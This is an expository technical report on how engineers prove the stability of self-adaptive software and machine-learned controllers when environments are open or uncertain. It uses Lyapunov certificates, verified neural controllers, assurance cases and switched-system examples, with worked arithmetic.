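# Proving the stability of self-adaptive systems that use machine learning in open worlds

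## Self-adaptive systems, stability and open worlds

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its environment while it runs, and changes its own behaviour or structure to keep meeting its goals. Examples include a web shop that rents more servers when traffic rises and a team of rescue robots that regroups to carry a casualty. In *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*, De Lemos, Giese and colleagues divide such a system into a managed system, which does the work that users care about, and a managing system, which monitors and alters the managed system. They call the managing system the adaptation system. Both parts operate in an environment that neither controls, which includes things like shoppers, the weather and other people's software.

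The two parts form a feedback loop, and feedback loops can oscillate. A managing system that reacts too strongly to a slow page may rent twenty servers, release them all a minute later because most are idle, and then face another slow page a minute after that. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with feedback, has methods for proving that a particular loop won't behave like this. The proofs start from a mathematical description of whatever the loop controls, which is hard to get for many self-adaptive systems. Parts of the managing system may also be produced by machine learning, so no designer wrote down their behaviour, and the system may run in places where nobody can list in advance the conditions it will meet. Whether anyone can still prove stability then depends a good deal on what "stability" and "conditions" mean.

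### The adaptation loop and where learning enters it

The managing system usually follows a loop, introduced by researchers at IBM, of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution over shared knowledge (MAPE-K). The auction website RUBiS, the test case in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (Cámara, Weyns and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the loop. The site must keep its average response time under a threshold. It has two adjustable settings, the number of web servers and a "dimmer" between 0 and 1 that sets the share of pages with optional extras such as recommendations.

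The monitor reads the response time and the rate of incoming requests, and updates the knowledge, which includes models of the site and its environment. The analyser compares the response time with the threshold. If the configuration has to change, it evaluates alternatives, such as one more server or the same servers with a lower dimmer. The planner picks one and works out the steps to reach it. The executor carries them out, and the monitor reads the result.

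Litoiu, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *What Can Control Theory Teach Us About Assurances in Self-Adaptive Software Systems?*, match these parts to those of a control loop: the threshold is the reference level, the gap between it and the measured response time is the error, planning and execution together are the controller, and the managed system is the plant (the thing being controlled). The match is loose in places. A factory controller sets a valve, which has a prompt and well-understood effect, whereas a reconfiguration plan is a sequence of operations with long lags and uncertain consequences. Litoiu and colleagues also point out, as does *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (2025), that MAPE-K lists what a managing system has to do but doesn't specify how strongly it should react. The strength of the reaction determines whether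 the loop settles, so a system can follow the MAPE-K pattern and still oscillate.

*Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviews 109 papers, none later than 2019, selected from 6,709. Machine learning supported the analysis stage of the adaptation loop in 83 of them, planning in 57, monitoring in 23 and execution in one. The counts overlap because one learner can serve several functions. Some learners predict the effect of an adaptation, and in 16 papers they narrowed a large set of configurations to a few worth analysing properly. Others help choose the adaptation. The most common use, in 36 papers, was updating the rules or policies by which a system adapts. The most common method across all the papers was model-free reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions and learns to favour those that earn reward, without building a model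 of the system it controls. Learners also model the system and its environment, for instance by forecasting the workload of a cloud service.

A learner can also be the controller. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (Weyns, Litoiu and colleagues, 2021) describes reinforcement learning that produces the control signal directly, and notes that making such a controller respect hard limits is not always straightforward. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys language models that analyse a situation and write the adaptation plan, and models that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Learning has also begun to be used in execution, where the older review found almost no learning at all.

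How to prove stability depends heavily on which of these jobs the learner has. A workload forecaster supplies a number to the loop, and its mistakes affect the plant through badly chosen actions. A learned controller is half of the closed loop (the plant and the controller acting on each other, analysed as one system), so any proof has to account for the network itself. If the learner keeps learning during operation, the loop that is running may differ from the one that was proved stable.

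### What stability means

"Stability" has several meanings in this literature. In *Control Strategies for Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Filieri, Maggio and colleagues call a system stable only if it converges to a resting point wherever it starts. Litoiu and colleagues first define stability as bounded inputs producing bounded outputs. Cámara and colleagues warn that software engineers and control theorists mean different things by the word, and give the control theorist's definition, which this report uses. Here x(t) denotes the state of the system at step t, measured as its distance from the resting point, so x = 0 is the desired state.

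*Stability* means that a small disturbance has only small effects. However narrow a band one draws around the resting point, there is some smaller band such that a system that starts inside the smaller one never leaves the larger:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

*Asymptotic stability* adds that the system comes back:

the system is stable, and x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ whenever |x(0)| is small enough.

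The *region of attraction* spells out "small enough". It is the set of starting states from which the system returns:

R = { x(0) : x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ }.

*Input-to-state stability* deals with disturbances d(t) that keep arriving, as they do in any real system:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |d|).

Here β decays to zero over time, so the effect of the initial state disappears, and γ is zero at zero and grows with the largest disturbance. Bounded disturbances therefore keep the state bounded, and when they stop, the state returns to equilibrium.

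The definition of stability needs a small change for software, because a site can't run 3.4 servers and so its response time may never land exactly on the target. Cámara and colleagues therefore require only that the error, once small, stay within a tolerance band for ever. The automatic checkers that software engineers already use can handle this condition.

The smallest example that shows all this has one state and one knob:

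x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k·x(t).

For example, x could be the excess load on a website. Without intervention, this excess is multiplied by a at each step, so it persists when a = 1 and grows when a > 1, as when impatient users keep reloading a slow page. The controller applies a correction u, and its gain k is how strongly it reacts. Combining the two equations gives the closed loop x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t).

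Control engineers who work on software usually ask about four properties, which this loop can illustrate. Suppose a = 1. With k = 2.1, the excess changes sign and grows by 10% at every step, so the loop lacks *stability*. With k = 0.1, the loop is stable but has a long *settling time*, because each step removes only a tenth of the excess and it takes 44 steps to get down to 1%. With k = 1.9, it also takes 44 steps, and the loop has *overshoot* because it swings to the opposite side of the target at each step, first by 90% of the original excess. With k = 1, the excess is gone in one step. *Accuracy* concerns the error that remains after the loop settles. If a constant extra load d arrives at every step, even the loop with k = 1 settles at x = d instead of zero. A controller that reacts only to the present error generally leaves such a remainder, and engineers remove it by adding a term that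 accumulates past errors.

Filieri and colleagues list robustness where others list accuracy. A robust loop reaches its target even when the model behind it is imprecise. This seems suited to an unpredictable environment, provided someone can supply the quantifiable bounds within which Litoiu and colleagues describe robustness.

### Closed and open worlds

A stability proof for a system that must work in more than one environment has this form: *for every environment in the set E, the closed loop is stable*. If someone writes E down before the proof begins, the proof belongs to a closed world. In the example an environment is just a value of a, and E might be every a between 0.5 and 1.5. Fix k = 1. Then

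x(t+1)² = (a − 1)²·x(t)² ≤ ¼·x(t)²,

because a − 1 is never larger than a half in either direction. The square of the excess shrinks to at most a quarter at each step, from any starting point, for every a in E. That proves asymptotic stability, with the whole number line as region of attraction. If disturbances keep coming, the same arithmetic gives |x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ·|x(0)| + 2·sup |d|, which is input-to-state stability with the numbers filled in. The quantity x² is a simple Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of the state that falls along every trajectory; for plants with many variables such functions are much harder to find, and researchers now train neural networks to propose them.

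A closed world can be large. Litoiu and colleagues imagine a service with between 100 and a million users, each sending between 0.1 and 40 requests a second. If an engineer designs for that whole range, E is very large, but the world is still closed because the engineer has specified E.

The terms come from software engineering. Baresi, Di Nitto and Ghezzi (2006), in *Toward Open-World Software*, argued that traditional development rested on a closed-world assumption, that the boundary between a system and its environment is known and fixed. They traced the assumption back to the waterfall model of 1970, in which engineers collect all the requirements before they design and build. More flexible methods had gradually relaxed it. In their view, it finally failed with software that has to find the components it works with while it runs. They describe a wearable medical device that, when its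 owner walks into a room, must discover and communicate with whatever components run the lights there, including ones its designers may never have heard of. Ghezzi, in *On the use of quantitative models for open-world software*, adds that independent parties develop and run the parts of a modern service and may change them unannounced, while the firm that assembled the parts may have signed a contract about how the whole service will perform.

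Baresi and colleagues wrote that developers can't foresee every change but must still define the boundaries within which a system may evolve. Without these boundaries, they wrote, self-managing systems "would soon go out of control." The boundaries limit how the system may change itself but put no limit on the environment, and a stability proof needs limits on both.

### Four ways a world can be open

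**A parameter leaves its expected range.** If a turns out to be 2.3, the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = 1.3·x(t), and the excess grows by 30% a step, or about fourteenfold in ten steps. The proof is still correct, but it covers only values of a between 0.5 and 1.5. Filieri and colleagues say that control theory's guarantees hold "under precise assumptions on the operating conditions", and the range of a is one such assumption. The loop can remain stable outside E. At a = 1.8 the proof no longer applies, but the excess still shrinks by a fifth at each step. With k = 1 the loop is asymptotically stable for every a between 0 and 2, so the engineer who proved the smaller claim has some margin but can't tell from that proof how much.

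This kind of openness is harder to see in a learned component, because the component's range of validity is often implicit in its training data. For example, a workload forecaster trained only on weekday traffic also has an environment set, even though nobody wrote it down.

**New variables or new structure appear.** New servers take time to start, so suppose the correction reaches the plant one step late and x(t+1) = a·x(t) − x(t−1). At a = 1, the middle of E, a site that begins with two readings of 1 continues with 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and repeats that cycle forever. The loop is still stable in the strict sense, since small starting values give a small oscillation, but it never settles. The same holds for every other a in E. With a delay of two steps, the oscillation at a = 1 grows by about 15% per step.

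Limiting the size of the correction causes a different problem, because the system can then recover only from small enough excesses. Suppose the correction again takes effect at once, but the site can run out of servers, so |u| cannot exceed 1, and a = 1.5. An excess of 1.8 still dies away, but an excess of 2.2 becomes 2.3, then 2.45, and keeps growing. The region of attraction has shrunk from the whole line to |x| < 2.

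Widening the interval for a would not have helped in either case, because no value of a describes a delay or a shortage of servers. Control theorists call behaviour that the model leaves out unmodelled dynamics. In software, the model may leave out an entire component. *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System* (Esterle, Porter and Woodcock, 2021) considers a system that replaces one of its components with another version while it runs. The neighbouring components keep their current internal state, and the new version may never have been tested with that state. The swap can happen at any moment, so in general no finite set of tests covers all the combinations.

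**The environment changes over time.** If a varies but stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the guarantee still holds in this example, because the inequality holds at each step separately and does not require a to be constant. (With several state variables this is no longer automatic, and switching between two stable regimes can make the whole system unstable.) Now suppose a starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 per step. After 50 steps it leaves E and the guarantee lapses, but disturbances begin to grow only after 100 steps. In between, the loop still damps disturbances, but more and more slowly, so someone who checks only whether the excess dies away will see nothing wrong.

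Ghezzi uses a gap of this kind. In his example, an online shop requires that express shipping fail for big-spending customers with a probability below 0.035, and the requirement holds under the assumed figures. Data from the running system then raise the estimated failure probability to 0.067, and a recalculation shows that the requirement is violated. If the data came from small spenders, the shop learns of the problem before any big spender experiences it. This works because the system monitors the assumption as well as the outcome. The method also needs a model in which somebody has already named the quantity that changes.

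**The environment reacts to the system.** Esterle and colleagues note that while a system adapts, its environment may adapt too. They describe four robots from one owner that are trying to form a particular shape. Another owner's robot arrives and completes the shape with three of them. If the three don't detect that the shape is complete, the fourth attaches itself and spoils it.

The scalar plant shows how a reaction from the environment can invalidate a stability proof. Suppose the environment reacts in proportion to the controller's effort, so that a = 1 + |u|. A rival service on the same hardware that takes more capacity whenever this one does would have roughly that effect. With k = 1 the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = |x(t)|·x(t). From 0.5 the excess falls to 0.25 and then to about 0.06, but from 1.2 it climbs to 1.44, 2.07 and 4.30. An engineer who tests this site with disturbances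 of up to 0.5 will measure values of a between 1 and 1.5, reasonably conclude that E runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and prove stability from every starting point. The actual region of attraction is |x| < 1. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, since all of them would fall inside E. If the engineer had known how a responds to u, they could have included that rule in the plant and proved stability only for |x| < 1.

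## How stability is proved when the environment is specified

The stability proof for the website took one line of algebra because the function x² was easy to guess and the closed loop had only one variable. For a drone controlled by a neural network, nobody can guess a suitable function or check it by hand. The proof follows the same logic, but researchers have automated most of the guessing and checking.

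### Why one step is enough

Write the closed loop as x(t+1) = F(x(t)), where F combines the plant and the controller, and the resting point is x = 0. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number. It must have V(0) = 0, and on some region X around the resting point it must satisfy

V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x in X other than 0.

Time doesn't appear in these conditions. Wherever the system is at step 900, it is at some point x, and if V falls from every point of X then it falls from that one. So a verifier never has to follow a trajectory. It checks a single step from everywhere in the region, and that covers all the later steps too. (If V and F are continuous, V can't level off above zero, so the state ends up at the resting point.)

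However, the argument only works while the state stays in X. Take the overshooting loop x(t+1) = −0.9·x(t) with V = x², and suppose an engineer has checked the interval from −1 to 3. V falls by 19% from every point except 0, but from x = 3 the state jumps to −2.7, outside the checked interval, where the real plant might do something else. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) deals with this by limiting the guarantee to a smaller set of starting states. The method finds the lowest value of V among the states outside X that the system might reach in one step from inside it, and keeps only the starting states in X where V is below that value. In the example, the reachable outside states run from −2.7 to −1, and V is at least 1 on all of them, which leaves the starting states with |x| < 1. From there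 the system can't jump out of X, since V would have to rise to 1 or more and V only falls. The next state therefore lies in the same smaller set, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use a version that also fixes the rate. They pick a box B of states, which they call the region of interest, and a level ρ. For every x in B with V(x) < ρ they require

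V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and F(x) in B.

The second requirement keeps the state inside the box. Every step removes at least a fraction κ of V, so V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ·V(x(0)). For the website with k = 1 and a between 0.5 and 1.5, κ was three quarters. The states in B with V(x) < ρ then form a certified part of the region of attraction.

### Training a controller and its certificate together

Older methods can also produce certificates automatically, but mostly for linear or polynomial controllers. Neural networks can represent many more controllers and candidates for V. Researchers often train the controller and V together, since a V that works for one controller may fail for another.

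Part of the work disappears if V has the right form. For their smaller systems, Shi and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)·x‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary neural network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Whatever φ turns out to be, V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Only the decrease remains to train and to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli penalise a failure to decrease at state x by

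max(0, V(F(x)) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero once a step from x lowers V by at least the margin δ.

The training has three phases, because starting both networks from random values often fails. In the first phase, the controller network learns to imitate a standard linear controller computed from a linearised model of the plant. Then V trains against that controller, and finally the two networks train together. Every ten rounds, the program takes random states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. Any state where V does not decrease is added to the training set as a counterexample. At the end of the third phase, a verifier checks the whole region cell by cell. If it can't confirm the decrease in some cell, training resumes with new counterexamples from the verifier.

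For each cell, the verifier computes an upper bound on the rise in V. If that bound is negative, this proves that V falls throughout the cell. A search for counterexamples can't prove this even if it finds none, because it tries only finitely many states.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested this on two plants with two states each, a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, and most runs took a few minutes. They also checked further rings around the original region without changing either network. For their best network design on the pendulum, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821, so the first certificate had covered about a sixth of the area that could be certified for the same two networks. On the vehicle, a quadratic V ended up with more than twice the certified area of the best neural V, even though a neural V is more flexible.

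### Training on regions instead of points

A network can satisfy the decrease condition at every point and still be very hard to verify, because overestimates over a region can be loose. For the website with a = 1.5 and k = 1, x(t+1) = x(t)/2, so V = x² falls by three quarters at each step. A simple verifier might bound the new and old values of V separately. On the interval from 1 to 3, the new value is at most 2.25 and the old value is at least 1, so these bounds show only that V rises by at most 1.25, which doesn't prove that V falls.

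The remedy is to split the interval in two. Between 2 and 3 the bound becomes 2.25 − 4 = −1.75, which proves that half. Between 1 and 2 it is 1 − 1 = 0, which just fails to be negative, but splitting that half again gives −0.44 and −1.25. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, splits further only where the bound is inconclusive. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Shi and colleagues use, computes much tighter bounds but also splits the state space when these are not enough. With a neural controller and six or eight states, there can be billions of pieces.

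Training on counterexamples doesn't keep that number down, because it doesn't use the bounds. CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, does use them in training. It trains on boxes of states that together cover the region of interest. For each box, it computes a certified upper bound on how badly any state inside violates the condition. The bound is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss. After each pass through the data, CT-BaB halves every box whose bound is still positive, along the dimension that gives the lowest loss. Another term in the loss rewards a large certified region, because otherwise training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

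The verifier still does the final check. Shi and colleagues modified it to start from the boxes that training has already split the region into, instead of from the whole region.

Their hardest tests use a 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. With state feedback, the controller receives all six state variables (two positions, a tilt angle and their speeds). With output feedback, it receives four distance readings from a laser sensor, and another network estimates the state from them. The proof then has to cover four true state variables and four estimation errors. They compare their results with those of Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), whose counterexample training had produced the previous best results.

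| 2D quadrotor | State feedback (6 variables) | Output feedback (8 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, Yang and colleagues | 1.1 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Verification, CT-BaB without the training boxes | 144 seconds | unfinished after 12 hours |
| Verification, CT-BaB with the training boxes | 49 seconds | 0.8 hours |
| Training plus verification, Yang and colleagues | 1.24 hours | 9.02 hours |
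| Training plus verification, CT-BaB | 1.51 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Certified region, relative to Yang and colleagues | 16 times larger | 164 times larger |

Much of CT-BaB's reduction in verification time comes from moving work into training. For state feedback, training time grew from 8 minutes to an hour and a half, and the total time rose slightly. For output feedback, the total time fell by more than two thirds, but 6% of the 20 million boxes were still unverified when training ended, and the verifier processed 2.7 billion subproblems to finish.

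The sizes of the regions are volumes in six or eight dimensions, so a large increase in size means a much smaller increase in width. If the growth is even, a region 164 times larger in eight dimensions is a little less than twice as wide in each direction, and one 16 times larger in six dimensions is about 60% wider. The certified regions fill about 1% of the region of interest with state feedback and about 0.1% with output feedback. They are wider in each direction than those percentages suggest, but the drone still has to start fairly close to its hovering position.

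Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known. The drone has a mass of 0.486 kg and arms 0.25 m long, gravity is 9.81 m/s², and there is no wind. The environment set E therefore contains exactly one environment. They name the small number of dimensions as a limitation, but the single environment restricts the result at least as much.

### Making room for more than one environment

A certificate for one model does cover some neighbouring ones. Suppose the true next state differs from the model's prediction by at most e, and V changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then

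V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x(t)) + L·e.

As long as the state stays in B and L·e is smaller than κ·ρ, V stays below ρ and eventually settles at or below about L·e/κ. The system stays near the resting point but no longer converges exactly to it. A larger κ gives more tolerance, but this tolerance is a by-product and may be tiny.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the tolerance in from the start. They work in continuous time, where the plant is ẋ = f(x, u) + G·d. Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, d is a disturbance, and G specifies which variables it pushes. Nobody knows d, but a known function ε(x) limits its size. V must fall even under the worst disturbance that ε allows:

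∇V·f(x, u) + ‖∇V·G‖·ε(x) < 0 whenever |x| ≥ μ.

Inside the radius μ, the disturbance may push the state away from the resting point, so the result is weaker than asymptotic stability. It guarantees only that after some finite time the state enters a ball around the resting point and stays there. Engineers call this ultimate boundedness, and it is usually the strongest guarantee possible when disturbances never stop.

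The function ε(x) now takes the place of E. The largest system that Wei and colleagues verified is a four-jointed industrial robot arm with eight state variables. Checking that V decreases took 9.5 hours on a GPU, or 5.1 hours when they required V to be half as steep. The disturbance is a vertical force on the arm's tip of at most 0.025 newtons, about the weight of a US penny. The theorem therefore holds for an arm whose masses and lengths are known and whose load is within that weight of the expected load.

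Their timings suggest that computing time rises steeply with the number of state variables. With V a two-layer network, the decrease check took 13 seconds for a cart balancing a pole (four state variables), 8 minutes for a quadrotor (six) and 9.5 hours for the arm (eight). The comparison is rough because the plants differ, but a worst-case analysis also shows steep growth. With bounds that use only the steepness of a function, the number of boxes can grow like (1/δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and δ is the required precision. Wei and colleagues also bound the curvature, which reduces the exponent to n/2. This greatly reduces the number of boxes, but the growth is still exponential in n.

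They sketch an extension to uncertain parameters, in which V would have to fall for every parameter value in a known set. This set is the closest match to the environment set in the website example. Sometimes checking the corners of the set is enough. For the website, checking a = 0.5 and a = 1.5 covers every value in between. When the corners are not enough, the verifier has to divide the parameter set as well as the state space, so each uncertain parameter adds a dimension to the search.

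**Learning the plant from data.** The works so far all start from a model. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) starts with an unknown plant and recorded measurements. It assumes that the resting point is known and that the plant has the form ẋ = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of terms, such as x₁, x₁² or sin x₂, and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. The list may include terms that the plant doesn't need. Exactly one A fits the data if there are at least as many samples as terms and no term's values across the samples are a linear combination of the others'.

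In the website example, suppose the engineer knows that x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) but not the value of a. The engineer can calculate a from one observation. If the excess was 0.8, the correction was −0.8 and the next excess was 0.4, then a = (0.4 + 0.8)/0.8 = 1.5.

Once they have A, Hu and colleagues train and verify a controller and a V for the identified model, much as others do for a known one. When the data contain perturbations, many matrices fit, and a robust version of their conditions covers all the models consistent with the data. These models form an environment set that comes from measurements instead of a designer's guess. The list Z replaces the designer's list of environments. If the plant contains a term that is missing from Z, the true plant may not be in the set.

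### Finding, checking and fitting

An attempt to certify stability can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The search may not find a V, the verifier may be unable to confirm the V that the search found, or the certificate may be correct for a model that doesn't describe the actual system.

Classical theorems guarantee that many kinds of stable systems have a Lyapunov function, but Wei and colleagues point out that the theorems typically don't show how to construct one. Searching the wrong family of functions can fail even when the system is stable. For example, the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ converges to zero from every starting point, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that it has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane.

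*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on this plant. With both variables ranging from −10 to 10, an existing tool that searches for polynomials succeeded in 12 seconds. The paper's own method, which uses networks of ReLU units (units that output either their input or zero, whichever is larger), took 8 seconds. With x₁ ranging from −100 to 100, the polynomial search hadn't finished after an hour, while the ReLU network took 19 seconds. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a system is unstable.

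AI models that search for mathematical objects are also well suited to finding V, since the hard part is often making a good guess. Shi and colleagues cite Alfarano and colleagues (2023), who used transformers, the type of network behind language models, and Zou and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to generate formulas for V. Both methods look for a Lyapunov function for a given system and don't train a controller alongside it.

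**Checking a certificate.** Yarbrough and colleagues use the structure of ReLU networks to make checking easier. These networks divide the state space into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece V is a linear function plus a constant. V therefore takes its lowest value on each piece at a corner, so the verifier only needs to check positivity at the corners. The slope of V is also constant on each piece, so the plant's dynamics are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. The verifier can then handle the pieces in parallel, using the exact dynamics instead of a linear approximation.

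Here E is a single closed loop with known, smooth dynamics on a bounded region. The largest system certified is a ten-variable model of an epidemic spreading over a network. Training and checking together took 77 seconds, and checking the finished function took about 3. A robot arm with only four state variables and a neural controller took 3,194 seconds in all, including 143 for a single check of the finished function. The time clearly depends on more than the number of variables. The epidemic model has no neural controller, and its V had 107 pieces, compared with 3,010 for the arm's.

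Yarbrough and colleagues also show that the checking problem is co-NP-complete. One bad state is enough to prove a candidate V wrong, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This limit applies to the worst case, so there is still plenty of room for faster verifiers on the cases that matter. Hu and colleagues note that over an unbounded state space, the problem is undecidable when the plant contains sines or the network contains tanh units, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case however long it runs. That is one reason why all these certificates cover bounded regions.

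Bounding the change in V is also difficult near the resting point. In the example with x(t+1) = x(t)/2, on the piece from 0 to h, the new value of V is at most h²/4 and the old value can be 0, so the simple bound on the change is positive however small h is. Tighter bounds have a similar problem, because the decrease itself shrinks to zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting point, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish asymptotic stability. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out a region that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction. Hu and colleagues cover the neighbourhood by analysing a linearised model there.

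Software errors are a more ordinary risk. In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported a neural controller for an aircraft model with six state variables. Yang and colleagues later found an implementation problem, and the training no longer worked once they fixed it. CT-BaB has since produced a verified controller for that model.

For self-adaptive software, delays could make checking harder than these robot examples suggest. If new servers take two minutes to start and the loop runs every ten seconds, the model has to include the last twelve corrections as extra state variables. This is routine for a linear loop, but the largest loops with neural controllers that Shi, Wei and their colleagues verified had only eight variables in total. Certifying the parts of a system separately would keep each check small, although the separate certificates don't automatically prove that the whole system is stable.

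**Fitting the model to the world.** In the earlier example of a website that can run out of servers, the shortage has no effect while the excess is at most 1. An engineer who collects data only in that range will find a = 1.5, and every reading will fit the model perfectly. The engineer can then use V = x² to prove that the model converges from every starting point, although the real site recovers only from an excess below 2.

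Even if an AI system found and checked certificates perfectly, the statement it proved would still begin with "if x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + u(t)". Whether that equation holds on the real site depends on the servers and can't be deduced from the model. Better proof search does help indirectly. If checks take less work, an engineer can use a larger E, with a range of masses for the drone or a heavier load on the robot arm, and a larger E is more likely to contain the real environment. The engineer still needs measurements, or knowledge of how the system is built, to decide how large E has to be.

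Wei and colleagues' method needs a nominal model and a bound on that model's error, and they state that it doesn't certify stability for an unknown model. The guarantee is as certain as the bound, so if the bound holds with 95% probability, the guarantee does too. They treat obtaining the bound as a separate problem. For a drone, much of that problem is weighing the drone and measuring the wind. For a web shop, it involves predicting what shoppers and other companies' software will do from data that describe only what they have done so far.

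## Why a stability proof does not split easily into parts

Checking a certificate takes much longer as the number of state variables grows, so engineers would like to certify a large system one part at a time. Safety engineers already do something similar in an assurance case, where they divide a claim about a system into smaller and smaller claims until a test or calculation can support each one. In *Challenges in Composing and Decomposing Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Schmerl, Andersson and colleagues apply this method to a self-adaptive news website and describe the difficulties.

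### Dividing a claim about a news website

The website, Znn, has a dispatcher that shares requests between two web servers, and a database that stores images. A managing system can add servers or reduce the detail of the pages. The claim is that Znn answers every request within 2 seconds at loads from 0 to 10,000 requests a second. In the example, engineers design one version of the site for normal loads and another, with more servers, for high loads. They then divide the claim into three:

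- The normal version answers within 2 seconds at 0 to 5,000 requests a second.
- The high-load version answers within 2 seconds at 5,000 to 10,000 requests a second.
- When the load moves from one range to the other, the site switches versions within 1 second.

Queueing theory and component tests can support the claims about the two versions. If the switch is also fast enough, the original claim seems to follow.

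Even if both versions meet their targets and no switch takes longer than a second, the site as a whole can still be too slow when the load hovers around 5,000 requests a second. Suppose the load crosses 5,000 every second, so the site is always in the middle of a switch, and it can handle only 4,000 requests a second during a switch because some servers are restarting. Its queue then grows by about 1,000 requests a second, and after eight seconds a new request has to wait 2 seconds before any server starts on it.

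Loads above 10,000 are missing as well. That gap is easier to see because the claim includes its range, but a news site may well get such loads on the day of a big story.

Schmerl and colleagues write that the controller should be stable, but their diagram has no branch for stability. Evidence about each of the two versions couldn't support such a branch, because the problem comes from switching between them.

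A stability proof is hard to split because some goals depend on several components and affect other goals. Forwarding each request to a server is a functional goal that belongs to one component, the dispatcher, which engineers can test regardless of the server pool. But response time depends on many components, and a site can meet its response-time target by renting far too many servers, so engineers have to assess speed and cost together. Safety and speed can also conflict when the system switches configurations, because a procedure that guarantees a safe switch may take longer than the one second allowed.

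Engineers also gather their evidence at different times. Model checking, which explores all the states of a model, is often too slow to run while the site is operating. Engineers can run it beforehand, but at that point they know less about the conditions the site will meet. If the site later switches to another variant of its dispatcher, results for the old one may no longer apply.

Finally, assurances that hold separately may not combine into an assurance for the whole system. Schmerl and colleagues imagine a second site, Zbay, working alongside Znn. Zbay handles payments over a secure connection and has a looser target of 5 seconds. If engineers establish the normal-load claim for Znn and the high-load claim for Zbay, the two claims don't guarantee Znn's 2-second target. As more sites join, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check. Even if engineers check every pair of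 assurances, three of them may still conflict.

### Two stable versions that are unstable together

Switching can cause instability even if it is instantaneous and no server ever restarts. Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of two queues from their normal lengths, and suppose the two versions of a site change them at each step by these matrices:

N = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and H = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

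In the normal version N, the new x₁ is 0.5·x₁ + 2·x₂ and the new x₂ is 0.5·x₂. In the high-load version H, the queues swap roles. Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. A discrete-time linear system is asymptotically stable exactly when all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so each version is stable.

If the system starts at x = (0, 1) and stays in N, the state goes to (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.13) and (1, 0.06), then shrinks toward zero. It grows at first because N adds twice the second deviation to the first before both decay. If the system instead alternates between N and H from the same start, the state goes to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). Each switch comes when one queue's deviation is large, and the newly active version adds twice that deviation to the other queue's. The product HN has a largest eigenvalue of about 4.49, so the state grows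 by that factor every two steps.

The growth doesn't contradict the separate stability proofs. Take the Lyapunov functions

V_N = x₁² + 32·x₂² and V_H = 32·x₁² + x₂².

V_N falls by at least half at every step in N, and V_H does the same in H. In the alternating run, V_N falls from 32 to 12 during the first step. The site then switches to H, where V_H for the same state is 128 and falls to 50. After the next switch, V_N is 579 and falls to 226. Both certificates are correct at every step, but each switch changes which function measures the state, and the new function has a much larger value there.

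### Sharing a function or waiting between switches

One remedy is to find a single V that falls at every step under both versions. The site is then stable whatever the order and frequency of switching. No such V exists for N and H, because the state can grow when they alternate, and a shared V would prove that it shrinks. If the 2 in each matrix is replaced by a smaller number c, the plain sum x₁² + x₂² works for every c below 0.75. At c = 0.75 the alternating state can stop shrinking, so in this example the simplest shared function covers every stable case.

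Other systems need more complicated functions. Dehghan (2014), in *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching*, notes that if a switched linear system is stable under arbitrary switching, a function made from several quadratic pieces, or one with flat-sided level sets, can prove it.

Another remedy is a minimum time between switches, which control theorists call a dwell time. At any state, neither V_N nor V_H is more than 32 times the other, so switching versions raises the value of the function in use by at most a factor of 32. Each step halves that value, so five steps in each version cancel the rise and six leave a net fall. A direct calculation shows that five steps are already enough, because any stay of five or more steps shortens the vector x by at least 37%. Four are not enough, because the state then grows by 0.8% in each cycle of eight steps.

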